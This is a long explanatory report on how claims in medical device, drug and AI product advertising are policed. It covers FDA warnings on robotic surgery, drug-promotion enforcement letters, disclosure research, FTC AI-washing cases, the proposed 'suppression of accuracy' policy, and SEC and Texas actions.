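The ruling did not establish that Intuitive had harmed Taylor. Because the surgeon had ignored specific warnings, the Supreme Court allowed the next jury to consider whether his negligence was the real cause. Josette Taylor would also have needed to persuade jurors that Harrison would have acted differently if Intuitive had warned it directly.

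Still, the duty matters for advertising, at least in Washington, because a hospital that has received the manufacturer's warnings can hardly claim it didn't know about the risks when its website mentions none of them.

### The FDA's cancer warnings

In February 2019, the FDA (2019) warned that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of surgical robots for mastectomy or for preventing or treating cancer. The warning came a few months after the LACC trial found worse survival among women who had minimally invasive surgery for cervical cancer. The agency also knew that some surgeons were using robots for mastectomy, a use it had not cleared. It advised patients to ask surgeons how many similar robotic operations they had done and how often complications occurred.

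The warning caused some confusion. In a press statement the same day, an FDA (2019) official said the agency had not authorized robots for "any cancer-related surgery," although it had cleared them years earlier to remove prostates. Intuitive said that surgeons and hospitals were unsure what the FDA meant, and that the agency later clarified its position on its website. The 2021 update was more precise, saying that the FDA had cleared robots for several operations that cancer patients commonly have, but had not evaluated whether those patients lived longer or stayed free of cancer. The update also said that any study of robotic mastectomy needed the FDA's permission and had to track recurrence and survival.

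FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment* objected that the agency was treating robots "almost as if they were therapeutics." The objection has some merit, since scalpel makers aren't expected to run cancer survival trials. But the LACC trial had given surgeons reason to think that the choice of technique could affect survival, and hospitals were advertising the robot as better at controlling cancer. Long-term evidence was also obtainable, since Intuitive later used records of patients' long-term survival to win clearance for revised prostate surgery labeling.

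In December 2025 the FDA changed its position on mastectomy and cleared one da Vinci model for nipple-sparing mastectomy, in which the surgeon removes the breast tissue but keeps the nipple and skin. Intuitive had changed only the labeling, not the machine, according to Innolitics' copy of the file. Its evidence was a test on one cadaver and a randomized trial of 53 women. Serious complications affected one of the 26 women who had robotic surgery and six of the 27 who had open surgery, a difference that chance could plausibly explain in so small a trial. The robotic operation took about 128 minutes per breast, against 85 for open surgery. The summary reports no data on recurrence or long-term survival, although the FDA had said in 2021 that such studies must track both.

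In a *Citizen Petition*, Noorchashm, Paasche-Orlow and Simon (2026), officers of a patient safety group, asked the FDA to withdraw the mastectomy clearance. They complained that the agency had removed its 2019 and 2021 warnings from its website in 2024 without explanation, then cleared the robot while a larger trial of the same operation was still running. They also noted that Intuitive's senior medical officer used to run the FDA office that oversees such reviews, though they offered no evidence that he had influenced this one. Their argument about the evidence does not depend on any conflict of interest, because a small trial with short follow-up can show that an operation is feasible but not that it keeps the cancer from returning.

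Hospitals began performing robotic nipple-sparing mastectomies before longer studies were available. By October 2026, the *Robotic Nipple-Sparing Mastectomy Adoption Tracker* (2026) listed 13 hospitals and practices, six of which had confirmed performing the operation. It also cautions readers that hospitals have made conflicting claims to be the first in the country. In September, the FDA issued draft guidance on surgical robots and planned a public workshop on autonomous and remote surgery (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*).

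### Why nobody policed the hospital websites

None of these actions dealt with the web pages where hospitals promised less pain and better cancer control. Neither the FDA nor the FTC has publicly explained why, so the reasons have to be inferred from their powers and the claims themselves.

The FDA regulates products, while the states license doctors and oversee medical practice. A hospital describing its surgical services is closer to practicing medicine than to selling a device. This helps explain why the FDA addressed its 2019 warning to patients and doctors and did not tell hospitals to change their advertising. But many hospital pages used Intuitive's own words and pictures, and the FDA could have examined that material as possible device labeling without interfering in medical decisions.

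The FTC has limited power over nonprofits, which would have prevented it from bringing a case against many hospitals. That limit would not have protected for-profit hospitals or Intuitive, which wrote some of the text. It also does not explain why state attorneys general, who can often act against nonprofits, did not step in.

Most of the claims were also one-sided rather than false. The FDA itself wrote in its 2019 and 2021 warnings that robotic surgery "may help reduce pain, blood loss, scarring, infection, and recovery time" compared with traditional surgery. Four of those five benefits were on most of the hospital pages. The hospitals usually left out the word "may" and the comparison, but a government lawyer would have had trouble explaining to a judge why the FDA's wording was fair and the hospitals' was unlawful. Even the Washington Supreme Court, in *Taylor*, stated that keyhole operations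 bring faster recovery and fewer complications "than alternative methods," without naming the methods.

This explanation does not work for claims about cancer. Hospitals that promised better cancer control in 2010 had very little evidence for it, so the FTC could have asked a for-profit hospital for its proof without showing that the claim was false. The limits on either agency also do not explain why nobody asked Intuitive to support the material it gave hospitals. The most likely remaining reason is that both agencies choose a small number of cases from a very large market, and a hospital's exaggerated web page is less urgent than a fake cancer cure.

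In March 2013, the American Congress of Obstetricians and Gynecologists told patients that robotic hysterectomy was best kept for unusual and complex cases. It estimated that using the robot for every hysterectomy would add $960 million to $1.9 billion a year to hysterectomy costs, KFF Health News reported. The statement gave women the comparison with ordinary keyhole surgery that about half of the gynecologic websites had omitted, but hospitals did not have to include it on their websites.

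## Has policing drug and device promotion changed what companies say?

Televised drug advertising is a better test of regulation than hospital websites advertising robotic surgery, which had almost no federal oversight. The FDA has had rules for prescription drug advertisements since 1963. If the rules worked well, most of the claims in these advertisements should be accurate.

Faerber and Kreling (2014), in *Content analysis of false and misleading claims in television advertising*, studied 168 commercials from nightly news broadcasts, half for prescription drugs and half for nonprescription drugs. They compared the most emphasized claim in each commercial with the evidence. About a third of the claims were objectively true, 57% were potentially misleading and 10% were false. The "potentially misleading" category included exaggerations and claims that left out information. It also included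 opinions and unreasonable links to a better lifestyle, so the law would treat some of these claims as puffery.

According to Scientific American's *Study Finds Most Drug Commercials Misleading*, 60% of prescription drug commercials, which the FDA oversees, were misleading or false, compared with 80% of nonprescription drug commercials, which the FTC oversees. The difference may come from the products, since many nonprescription drugs are old and hard to tell apart, which tempts sellers to rely on vague praise.

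The allergy drug Claritin allows a fairer comparison because it moved from one regulator to the other. Faerber said its commercials made six times as many claims about its benefits once people could buy it without a prescription. The drug was the same, so the rules probably mattered, but sellers also had more reason to promote its benefits once viewers could buy it themselves. The additional claims were not necessarily false.

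There is little newer evidence. In 2025 the FDA cited a 2024 review that found benefits in 100% of drug companies' social media posts and possible harms in only 33%. *FDA's Crackdown on Deceptive Ads* (Levy, 2025) traced those figures to posts from 2013 and 2014. The same FDA announcement said that 88% of advertisements for top-selling drugs came from people and organizations that broke the fair balance guidelines, but that figure was based on YouTube videos from a single month in 2009. Levy, a lawyer who writes for a blog read by the drug industry, pointed out that the FDA would not accept evidence like this from a drug company.

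### Few letters, many advertisements

The FDA's Office of Prescription Drug Promotion sends most of the agency's letters about drug advertising. Nguyen, Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues counted the letters from 1997 to 2011 in *Changes in FDA enforcement activities following changes in federal administration* (2013). Trade publications, law firms and the office itself have published later totals, which sometimes differ by a letter or two.

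| Year | Warning and untitled letters about drug promotion |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 162 |
| 2001 | 69 |
| 2002 | 27 |
| 2007 | 20 |
| 2010 | 52 |
| 2014 | 11 |
| 2017 | 4 |
| 2019 | 10 |
| 2022 | 4 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | 5 |
| 2025 | 74 (to manufacturers only) |

The FDA described this decline misleadingly when it announced its 2025 campaign. It said it used to send more than a hundred warning letters a year, but sent one in 2023 and none in 2024. Most of the promotion office's letters in the 1990s were milder untitled letters, and from 1997 to 2000 the office averaged only about seven warning letters a year. Counting both kinds, the total still fell steeply, from 162 letters to five.

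Part of the decline had a bureaucratic cause. From late 2001 the health department required the FDA's chief lawyer to review every draft letter, and the number the office sent fell from 69 to 27 in a year. Congressional investigators concluded in 2006 that better behavior did not explain the fall in FDA letters generally, because inspectors were finding as many violations as before. Brennan (2019) noted in *OPDP Enforcement Letters in 2018* that the later decline coincided with court rulings that protected some truthful off-label statements.

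Companies may also have become more careful, as the trade publication Pink Sheet suggested. They can ask the promotion office to comment on a campaign before it launches. The public never sees the claims they drop as a result, and letter counts don't include these reviews.

Companies' care probably doesn't fully explain why the office sends so few letters, given the volume of advertising. In 2022 the office received more than 140,000 promotional pieces and sent four letters, according to its newsletter, FDA's *The Brief Summary*. The count alone can't show whether the office is deterring violations or neglecting to look for them, because either could produce few letters. Faerber and Kreling's results suggest some neglect. The commercials they studied aired between 2008 and 2010, when the office was sending 21 to 52 letters a year about all drug promotion, and more than half of the prescription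 commercials still made a doubtful main claim.

### The campaign that began in September 2025

On September 9, 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum telling the health secretary to make drug advertisers provide more information about risks. The FDA announced the same day that it was sending thousands of general warnings to drug companies and about 100 cease-and-desist letters over particular advertisements. By September 16 it had posted 75 letters dated September 9, including 40 untitled letters (Levy and Wicks, 2025, *FDA's Crackdown on Rx Drug Promotion Ramps Up with Release of Letters*).

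The FDA sent more than 200 letters about drug promotion in 2025, the most in nearly 25 years, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *2025 Year in Review* (2026). Only 74 went to manufacturers, and 42 of those concerned television commercials. Most of the rest went to online retailers, telehealth companies and compounding pharmacies, which mix their own versions of drugs. The FDA does not approve compounded drugs, so a seller who calls one equivalent to an approved product makes a claim that no regulator has checked.

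FDA reviewers mostly objected to how commercials presented the risks, citing small text, quick scene changes, dancing and upbeat music. They rarely accused manufacturers of stating something false. Hall Render's *A Turning Point for OPDP* (2025), another law firm's analysis, describes three letters to one company, each objecting to distracting images or music in a different commercial for the same diabetes, heart and kidney drug. Reviewers also criticized a commercial for a treatment for a rare tumor because its before-and-after scenes implied that every patient would return to normal life.

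The agency took an unusually broad view of who was responsible for a claim. It sent warning letters to Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk over an Oprah Winfrey television special about weight-loss drugs, in which participants described the risks as "overhyped." The companies had not sponsored the program, but their executives appeared in it, as did doctors they had paid as consultants. Lawyers at King & Spalding considered this a drastic change because the doctors seemed to be speaking for themselves.

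On September 9, 2025, the FDA sent 58 warning letters about erectile dysfunction drugs and compounded versions of GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. In March 2026 it wrote to 30 telehealth companies about misleading marketing of compounded GLP-1 drugs, according to Tiber Creek Group's *FDA Regulation of Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertising*. The later letters suggest that the earlier ones had not stopped such claims across the industry, even if the companies that received the earlier ones had complied.

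The number of letters kept growing. *Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Video Advertising Bureau, which represents television companies, counted 296 letters between September 9, 2025 and September 30, 2026. Of these, 52 named television commercials and 201 were warning letters about branded websites.

The bureau also found that commercials had grown longer. In the second quarter of 2026, 80% of prescription drug commercials ran at least 45 seconds, up from 68% two years earlier. The bureau linked this to pressure from regulators, but Rijo noticed that most of the change came before September 2025. The 2023 rule on risk statements, which took effect in late 2024, fits that timing better than the letters do. A longer commercial can still be misleading, and nobody has yet repeated Faerber and Kreling's check on commercials made since the campaign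 began.

Medical devices saw no comparable campaign. In October 2025, Morgan Lewis' *Marketing Medical Devices*, an article for device companies, said that FDA action based only on a device's labeling had been rare for about ten years and had not increased. King & Spalding counted 32 warning letters about device marketing in 2025. Twenty concerned devices that lacked the required clearance or approval, often because the seller had changed the device or claimed a new use, and two of those letters raised issues about devices with AI-based algorithms. The other 12 went to sellers of breast binders, mostly over claims that the FDA thought went beyond the binders' exempt medical uses. The FDA still mainly checked whether it had authorized a use, and it did not challenge claims like "less pain."

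### Ending the "adequate provision" allowance

Since 1997, drug commercials have been allowed to state just the main risks and send viewers elsewhere for the full summary. The FDA now calls this a loophole and plans to end it.

The government's regulatory agenda scheduled the proposal for December 2026. In mid-November the rule was "still in the early stages," according to *FDA's Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again* (Zywicki, 2026), an opinion article against it. Publishing the proposal would not change what companies must do. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate Adequate Provision Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* expects 60 to 90 days for public comment, after which the FDA would still have to write a final rule and probably defend it in court. The last major rule on broadcast drug advertising took more than 13 years, from its proposal in March 2010 (FDA, *Direct-to-Consumer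 Prescription Drug Advertisements*, 2010) to the final version in November 2023.

Axios' *Trump plan could make drug ad safety warnings even longer* (2026) reports that the administration has said the change is not a ban. Many lawyers think it would work as one, because commercials containing the full summary would be too long to afford. Zywicki quotes the FDA's forecast of "a decrease or cessation of product advertising." In July 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen petitioned the FDA to ban consumer advertising of prescription drugs, arguing that better enforcement could not fix the advertising's harms.

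Levy and Wasserstein (2026) raise a better objection in *Coming Soon*, that viewers might understand less. In its earlier advice on print advertisements, the FDA itself told companies to concentrate on the most important risks and not to list every one. A magazine reader can at least reread a long list, which a television viewer usually won't do.

### What people learn from disclosures

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, physicians then at Dartmouth, designed the Drug Facts Box as an alternative to the small print in drug advertisements. It is a short table that shows, in plain numbers, what happened to people who took a drug and to people who did not. *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009), which they wrote with Gilbert Welch, reports two randomized trials of the box with a few hundred American adults. Everyone received real magazine advertisements, but one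 group's copies had the box in place of the usual page of small print.

In one trial, people compared two heartburn drugs that had similar side effects, but one worked much better. Asked which they would take if both were free, 68% of those who had seen the box chose the better drug, against 31% of those with the small print. The other trial included a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol to prevent heart attacks. Of those who had seen the box, 72% correctly stated the size of the statin's benefit, against 9% of those with the small print. Most of the small-print group overestimated the benefit, often by a factor of ten or more.

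The small print met the legal requirement but left most readers badly wrong about the drug's benefit. More careful reading would have helped few of them, because the page gave a long list of risks and little help in judging how much the drug would do for them. The trials tested people who had agreed to read the material, so the drug facts box would probably help less in ordinary life. Congress told the health department in 2010 to consider such a format, but the FDA has never required it. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a research review, finds that drug advertisements still rarely put numbers on benefits and present harms in long lists.

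The FDA used experiments for its 2023 rule. Its researchers showed people different versions of a commercial for an invented drug, and viewers understood the risks better when they appeared as text on screen while the narrator read them, as the rule now requires. But viewers of commercials that follow the rule still do not learn how likely each risk is or how much the drug helps.

Correcting a false belief is harder than preventing it. For decades Warner-Lambert advertised Listerine mouthwash as protection against colds and sore throats. In 1975 the FTC ordered the company to state in its next $10 million or so of advertising that Listerine would not help prevent colds or sore throats or lessen their severity, and a federal appeals court upheld most of the order in 1977. Surveys for the FTC, reviewed in *Marketing's "Scarlet Letter"* (Wilkie, McNeill and Mazis, 1984), found that use of mouthwash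 for colds and sore throats fell by about 40%. But more than half of Listerine users still rated its effect on colds and sore throats as an important reason for buying it.

### Penalties and sales

The FDA's letters do not impose fines. The largest penalties come from the Justice Department, usually for off-label promotion of drugs that government health programs paid for. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $3 billion, in part for promoting the antidepressant Paxil for children, a use the FDA had not approved. The next year Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay at least $2.2 billion in a case partly about the antipsychotic Risperdal, according to *Rate of FDA Warning Letters and Untitled Letters*, a student paper.

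The *New York Times* article *Glaxo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion in Fraud Settlement* (Thomas and Schmidt, 2012) compared the penalty with US sales of the three main drugs in the case. During the years the settlement covered, Paxil brought in $11.6 billion, Avandia $10.4 billion and Wellbutrin $5.9 billion. The penalty was about 11% of the $27.9 billion total. This comparison is rough. Many of those sales were for approved uses, so the company gained much less than $27.9 billion from illegal promotion. But the penalty for that promotion was also less than $3 billion, because part of the settlement resolved other allegations, including that the company withheld safety data about Avandia.

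Even a penalty larger than the gain may not deter a company that expects to escape it. Suppose off-label promotion would earn $1 billion in extra profit, and the chance of being caught and paying $3 billion is one in four. The expected penalty is $750 million, so the promotion is profitable on average. To make it unprofitable, the government would have to raise the penalty above $4 billion or catch more companies.

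Off-label promotion is hard to catch because much of it happens in private. Kesselheim, Mello and Studdert (2011), in *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals*, studied 41 whistleblower complaints from 18 federal cases. In 35 of the complaints, insiders alleged that companies had promoted a drug for a disease it was not approved to treat, and in all 41 they described tactics aimed at doctors, such as sales visits and payments. These were allegations, and unreported cases might look different. Still, an FDA reviewer who read every public advertisement would have missed most of what the whistleblowers described. Strict rules for public claims may have pushed some companies to make their boldest claims in private.

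### What would companies have said without the rules?

Any estimate of the value of these rules has to account for advertising's benefits. Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of Patients' Requests for Direct-to-Consumer Advertised Antidepressants*, sent actors to doctors who did not know which patients were real. Some actors described major depression. Of these, 98% received at least minimally acceptable care when they asked for medicine in general terms, compared with 90% when they asked for an advertised brand and 56% when they asked for nothing. Other actors described a milder reaction to stress, for which antidepressants were of doubtful value. Doctors prescribed one to 55% of those who named the brand and 10% of those who made no request.

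Prompting patients to speak up therefore helped the seriously ill but led to unnecessary prescriptions for others. A rule that drove drug commercials off television would reduce both effects. It would leave people with untreated depression worse off unless something else prompted them to see a doctor. For these patients, though, the actors' general requests worked at least as well as requests for a specific brand.

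The FDA's effect on American advertising is hard to isolate because the agency's rules changed alongside the drugs, the media and the courts' view of free speech. Norway offers a cleaner comparison because its law on drug advertising barely changed for 20 years while enforcement increased. *Written drug promotion from pharmaceutical companies to general practitioners* (Almås, Stangebye and colleagues, 2025) checked claims in advertising mailed to family doctors against the sources the companies cited.

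| Claims in Norwegian mailings | 2004 | 2012 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clinically relevant | 48% | 56% | 78% |
| False | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| Number of claims checked | 261 | 156 | 78 |

Over this period the regulator received more money for enforcement, and companies now have to send it all promotional material before using it. The industry also wrote its own detailed rules and trained its staff, so the change cannot be credited to government enforcement alone. The researchers knew which year each mailing came from and had no outside check on their judgments.

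The mailings became much rarer. In 2004, three doctors collected 355 of them in three months, or about 39 per doctor each month. In 2023–24, 15 doctors collected 275 in six months, or about three per doctor each month. Companies may have stopped making their weakest claims or moved them to websites, sales visits and social media, which the researchers did not examine. The researchers also counted a claim as correct as long as it matched its source, and in the latest period 59% of the articles that companies cited had authors with declared conflicts of interest.

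## How are claims about what AI systems can do policed now?

AI companies in the United States do not have to send their advertising to a regulator before they use it, as Norwegian drug companies do. The FTC looks at their claims only after customers have seen them, and it judges them the same way it judged the advertisements for pomegranate juice. Since 2024 it has brought a series of cases over AI washing, which covers both false claims that a product uses AI and exaggerated claims about what its AI achieves. Five of these cases show the range.

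| Company and product | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, a legal chatbot | "The world's first robot lawyer," able to replace a human one | The company never tested the chatbot against a lawyer's work | $193,000, a notice to past subscribers, and no more claims to match a lawyer without evidence |
| Evolv, AI security scanners | Detects all weapons, ignores harmless items, and cuts labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors | The scanners missed weapons in schools and flagged laptops and water bottles | Some schools may cancel their contracts, and Evolv may not misrepresent its accuracy or its testing |
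| Workado, a detector of AI writing | 98% accurate | 53% accurate on general-purpose text | No accuracy claims without reliable evidence |
| Air AI, a phone agent and business coaching | Replaces customer service staff and earns buyers back tens of thousands of dollars | Many buyers never recovered their money, and the company rarely paid promised refunds | An $18 million judgment, mostly suspended, and a ban on selling business opportunities |
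| Cox Media Group and two smaller firms, "Active Listening" advertising | AI picks up conversations through smart devices, with consumers' consent, to target local ads | The firms used no voice data, had no consent, and resold email lists | $930,000 to repay customers, and a ban on similar misrepresentations |

All of these companies settled, so none of the FTC's allegations went to trial. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied them, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*, and Cox's orders include the same statement.

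DoNotPay had no relevant evidence. The FTC charged that the company did not check whether its chatbot wrote legal documents as well as a human lawyer and hired no attorneys to assess the quality of its legal features.

Workado had evidence for a narrower claim than the one it made. According to the FTC (2025), it advertised its accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. A customer who checked 100 documents would have expected about two mistakes based on the advertisement, but about 47 based on the independent test that the FTC cited. The final order lets Workado advertise its accuracy again once it has the evidence. The company must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance for four years. The terms the FTC announced include no payment, but another unsupported claim could break the order, which can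 cost up to $53,088 per violation.

Evolv's scanners were in more than 800 schools across 40 states. The FTC alleged that in October 2022 a student brought a seven-inch knife past one of them and stabbed another student. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and half of the screenings produced false alarms. With any detector, a setting that catches more knives will also flag more harmless items, such as water bottles. Evolv had advertised high detection and few false alarms as though one setting delivered both.

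The complaint's second count concerned the evidence itself. Evolv had promoted a report from a sports security center as validation by a "fully independent" third party. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarizes the allegations that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored luncheons at its conferences. Cochrane's reviewers suspected these kinds of influence in company-sponsored drug trials. The FTC did not need to prove that the test was wrong, because calling it independent was itself a claim. AI developers that pay outside groups to test their models and then advertise the results could face the same charge.

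In the Cox case, the companies told small businesses that consumers had "opted in" to having their conversations monitored, on the theory that people agree to it when they click through an app's terms of service. The FTC said this was not consent, and that the product would have broken the law if it had really listened in on that basis.

The FTC also charged the two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, with giving Cox the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive its customers. They had supplied marketing materials, sales pitches and answers to customers' questions. Intuitive similarly gave hospitals ready-made text, although its robot did exist. An AI developer that writes sales copy for companies that resell its model could be liable for that copy in the same way.

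### Thirteen cases, mostly against small sellers

DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counted the Cox case, announced in May 2026, as the thirteenth AI-washing case since 2024. DiResta's *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026) surveyed the agency's AI work that August and described no newer case, so the total was probably still thirteen when the FTC made the Cox orders final on August 27. The FDA sent many times that number of letters about drug promotion in 2025 alone. The small number of FTC cases does not mean the agency sees few problems, since FTC chairman Ferguson said in December 2025 that AI companies' claims were "not infrequently" found to be "wildly inaccurate."

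Seven of the last eight cases concerned claims made to other businesses, often very small ones. Several defendants sold ways to make money. FBA Machine guaranteed income from online stores supposedly run by AI-powered software, and the FTC alleged that it took more than $15 million from its customers. Growth Cave said its AI software would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of running an online course. According to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026), the FTC alleged that users had to upload advertisements, set appointments and enter messages by hand. The FTC now uses almost the same sentence in each of these cases to bar the seller from misrepresenting that a product will use AI to increase profits, effectiveness or efficiency. The wording covers both sellers with no AI and sellers whose AI does not help.

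The law on refunds may help explain why the FTC brings so many cases of this kind. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not recover money in court under the part of the FTC Act it had long used for that purpose, because that part allows only orders about present and future conduct. If a company has broken only the FTC Act, the agency must first win an administrative order and then sue in federal court to get money back. Sellers of business schemes usually break other rules too. The FTC (2025) charged Air AI under its telemarketing and business opportunity rules, which let the agency seek refunds in court without first winning an administrative order.

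That route does not help if the money is gone. Air AI's operators must pay only $50,000 of the $18 million judgment because the FTC accepted that they could not afford more. According to the original complaint, some customers had each lost as much as $250,000, five times the whole payment.

The limit on refunds also affected the Evolv settlement. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak objected that letting schools out of their contracts was a form of compensation the FTC had no power to obtain in that kind of case. Ferguson disagreed because the order only stopped Evolv from collecting future payments, but he thought the order was at "the very edge" of the agency's authority. A school that had already paid for scanners would get no refund under the order.

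A company that sells an AI product can also have to pay a large sum over claims that aren't about AI. Cleo AI agreed in March 2025 to pay $17 million over its promises of quick cash advances. It used AI to decide how much each subscriber could borrow, but the FTC objected to what the company told people about the amounts and timing, according to Kim, a lawyer at Covington.

None of these companies trains a leading general-purpose model. The FTC's AI announcements through July 2026 include no charge against OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta over a capability claim. The agency opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and several states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety, but those actions concern harm to users.

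The FTC has not explained this gap, so the reasons have to be inferred. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot that falls short of its advertising loses little and can cancel, while a buyer of Air AI's program might lose a house deposit. The large developers also tend to advertise scores on named tests. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. OpenAI was describing a test it had run, whereas DoNotPay promised a lawyer's service without testing it. Some readers will have concluded that GPT-4 could do much of a lawyer's work, and the FTC could call that an implied claim. But it would have to show that enough consumers read the announcement that way. It would then have to settle what "much of a lawyer's work" means, which is the same difficulty Ohlhausen raised about the "accurate" mole apps.

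### The Rytr order

In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to reconsider AI policies inherited from the Biden administration. In the AI Action Plan that followed in July, the White House told the FTC to ensure that its older investigations did not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation," and to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that did.

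The FTC applied this instruction to Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool whose uses included writing customer reviews. During the Biden administration, the FTC had alleged that Rytr gave users the means to post deceptive reviews, and that a service able to produce many reviews without regard to their accuracy was unfair in itself. Rytr agreed to stop offering any review-writing service.

On December 22, 2025, the Commission reopened the case and set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not described a violation of the law. The complaint did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive marketing, that the tool was inherently deceptive, or that the company knew or had reason to know its customers would use it to break the law. The Commission relied on Ferguson's earlier dissent, in which he argued that a tool should not be illegal merely because "someone might use it for fraud."

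This was a smaller change for advertising than it may sound, because nobody had accused Rytr of misdescribing its product, which did write reviews as the company said. DiResta calls the current policy a "dual approach," in which the FTC has pulled back from treating AI tools themselves as unlawful but still pursues false statements about what they can do. The record fits that description, since the same leadership filed the Workado, Air AI and Cox cases and finished several business-scheme cases that its predecessors had started.

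Medical law draws a similar line between off-label prescribing and off-label promotion. By that reasoning, the case against Rytr would depend on whether it had encouraged fake reviews. Selling a review-writing feature is weak evidence that it had, since honest customers might want help with their wording. The December 2025 order also allowed for cases like Cox. In it, the Commission described supplying deceptive marketing materials to a seller as a proper example of providing the means to deceive. Five months later it charged MindSift and 1010 Digital Works with doing that, DLA Piper noted.

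### A proposed policy on "suppression of accuracy"

In July 2026 the FTC shifted its attention from what developers say about their models to the answers those models give. A December 2025 executive order had told it to explain how the FTC Act applies to state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs of AI models." The agency responded on July 1 with a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

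Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* summarizes the agency's argument. AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems, and so claim, openly or by implication, that the systems give the best answers the technology reasonably allows. Users therefore expect accuracy unless told otherwise. A developer that quietly steers the answers toward another goal is probably deceiving them, whatever its motive. The FTC's examples include a model trained to distort factual answers for ideological reasons and a developer that changes outputs to avoid liability under Colorado's AI law. The agency argues that federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with federal rules in this way.

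The FTC does not regard a wrong answer as a violation in itself. A chatbot that invents a court case because of the technology's limits has not necessarily deceived anyone in the legal sense. But DiResta reports that a company may deceive its customers if it misstates how likely its system is to be wrong. A developer that advertises a 1% error rate would therefore need evidence that the figure holds for the uses it is selling, much as Workado needed evidence about ordinary prose. A developer that publishes no error rate avoids this requirement, so the rule by itself gives companies a reason to say less about errors.

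The substantiation test covers implied claims. If, as the proposal's wider theory holds, every AI company implies that its system gives the best answers reasonably achievable, then each should have evidence for that claim, even if its advertisements never mention accuracy. Covington's lawyers read the statement more narrowly. Their blog, Inside Privacy (2026), describes the statement's focus as undisclosed objectives, in contrast to the FTC's earlier cases about exaggerated capabilities.

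The FTC supports its view of users partly with one developer's finding that people accept AI outputs without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence that errors will go unnoticed, and so a reason to police error rates strictly. It is weaker evidence of what users believe a system is designed to do. People may skip the check because they trust the system, because the answer does not matter much, or because checking would take longer than doing the task themselves.

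Companies could avoid liability by clearly telling users that a system puts another objective ahead of their requests. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. Steptoe points out that the FTC gives little guidance on what disclosure would be enough. A notice such as "AI can make mistakes" warns people that errors happen, but gives no information about how often or on what kinds of question.

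The FTC's policy statement has little legal weight. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls a policy statement the least binding tool the FTC has, and finds it odd that the agency asked for comments on a draft, which it had not done with earlier statements. All but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. The exception, which matches Air AI, is an ordinary false-advertising case about an AI tool that supposedly replaced customer service staff. The FTC has therefore never shown how it would prove that a developer secretly steered a model's answers.

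Public comments closed on July 31, 2026, and the statement was still a proposal in late August. The digital rights group EFF, with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, asked the FTC to withdraw it, partly on free speech grounds. The libertarian Cato Institute agreed with the criticism of state laws but urged the agency to be restrained about its own powers. The statement would not bind courts even if the FTC adopted it unchanged. The agency can already bring a case over a false error rate under its existing rules.

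### Investors, Texas and Apple's rivals

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors, and it began acting against AI washing (exaggerated claims about using AI) at about the same time as the FTC. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges. Delphia had said that its AI used clients' data to choose investments, but the SEC found that the firm did not have the capabilities it described.

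In two later cases, people did work that companies credited to AI. Presto Automation said its voice system for drive-through restaurants removed the need for staff to take orders. The SEC found in January 2025 that most orders had needed human help. That April, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors were doing it by hand. In both cases, investigators could test the claim by finding out who did the work. It is much harder for an investor to find out whether a real model is less capable than its developer says.

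The Texas attorney general has come closest to policing claims about error rates. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold AI software that summarized patients' records for hospital staff, and at least four large Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination" rate below 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is something the software made up. In September 2024, Texas announced a settlement over allegations that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

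Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor support it. Suppose 500 of 100,000 summaries contain a mistake, and the company's reviewers consider one of those mistakes severe. The advertised rate would be 1 in 100,000, even though 1 summary in 200 contains a mistake. A hospital that knew how the company defined "severe" could ask how the reviewers had treated, for example, a wrong dose that a nurse would probably notice. The Texas remedy gives buyers that definition without requiring the state to decide which errors are severe. It is the closest equivalent in AI enforcement to the brief statement in device advertising, though it applies to only one company.

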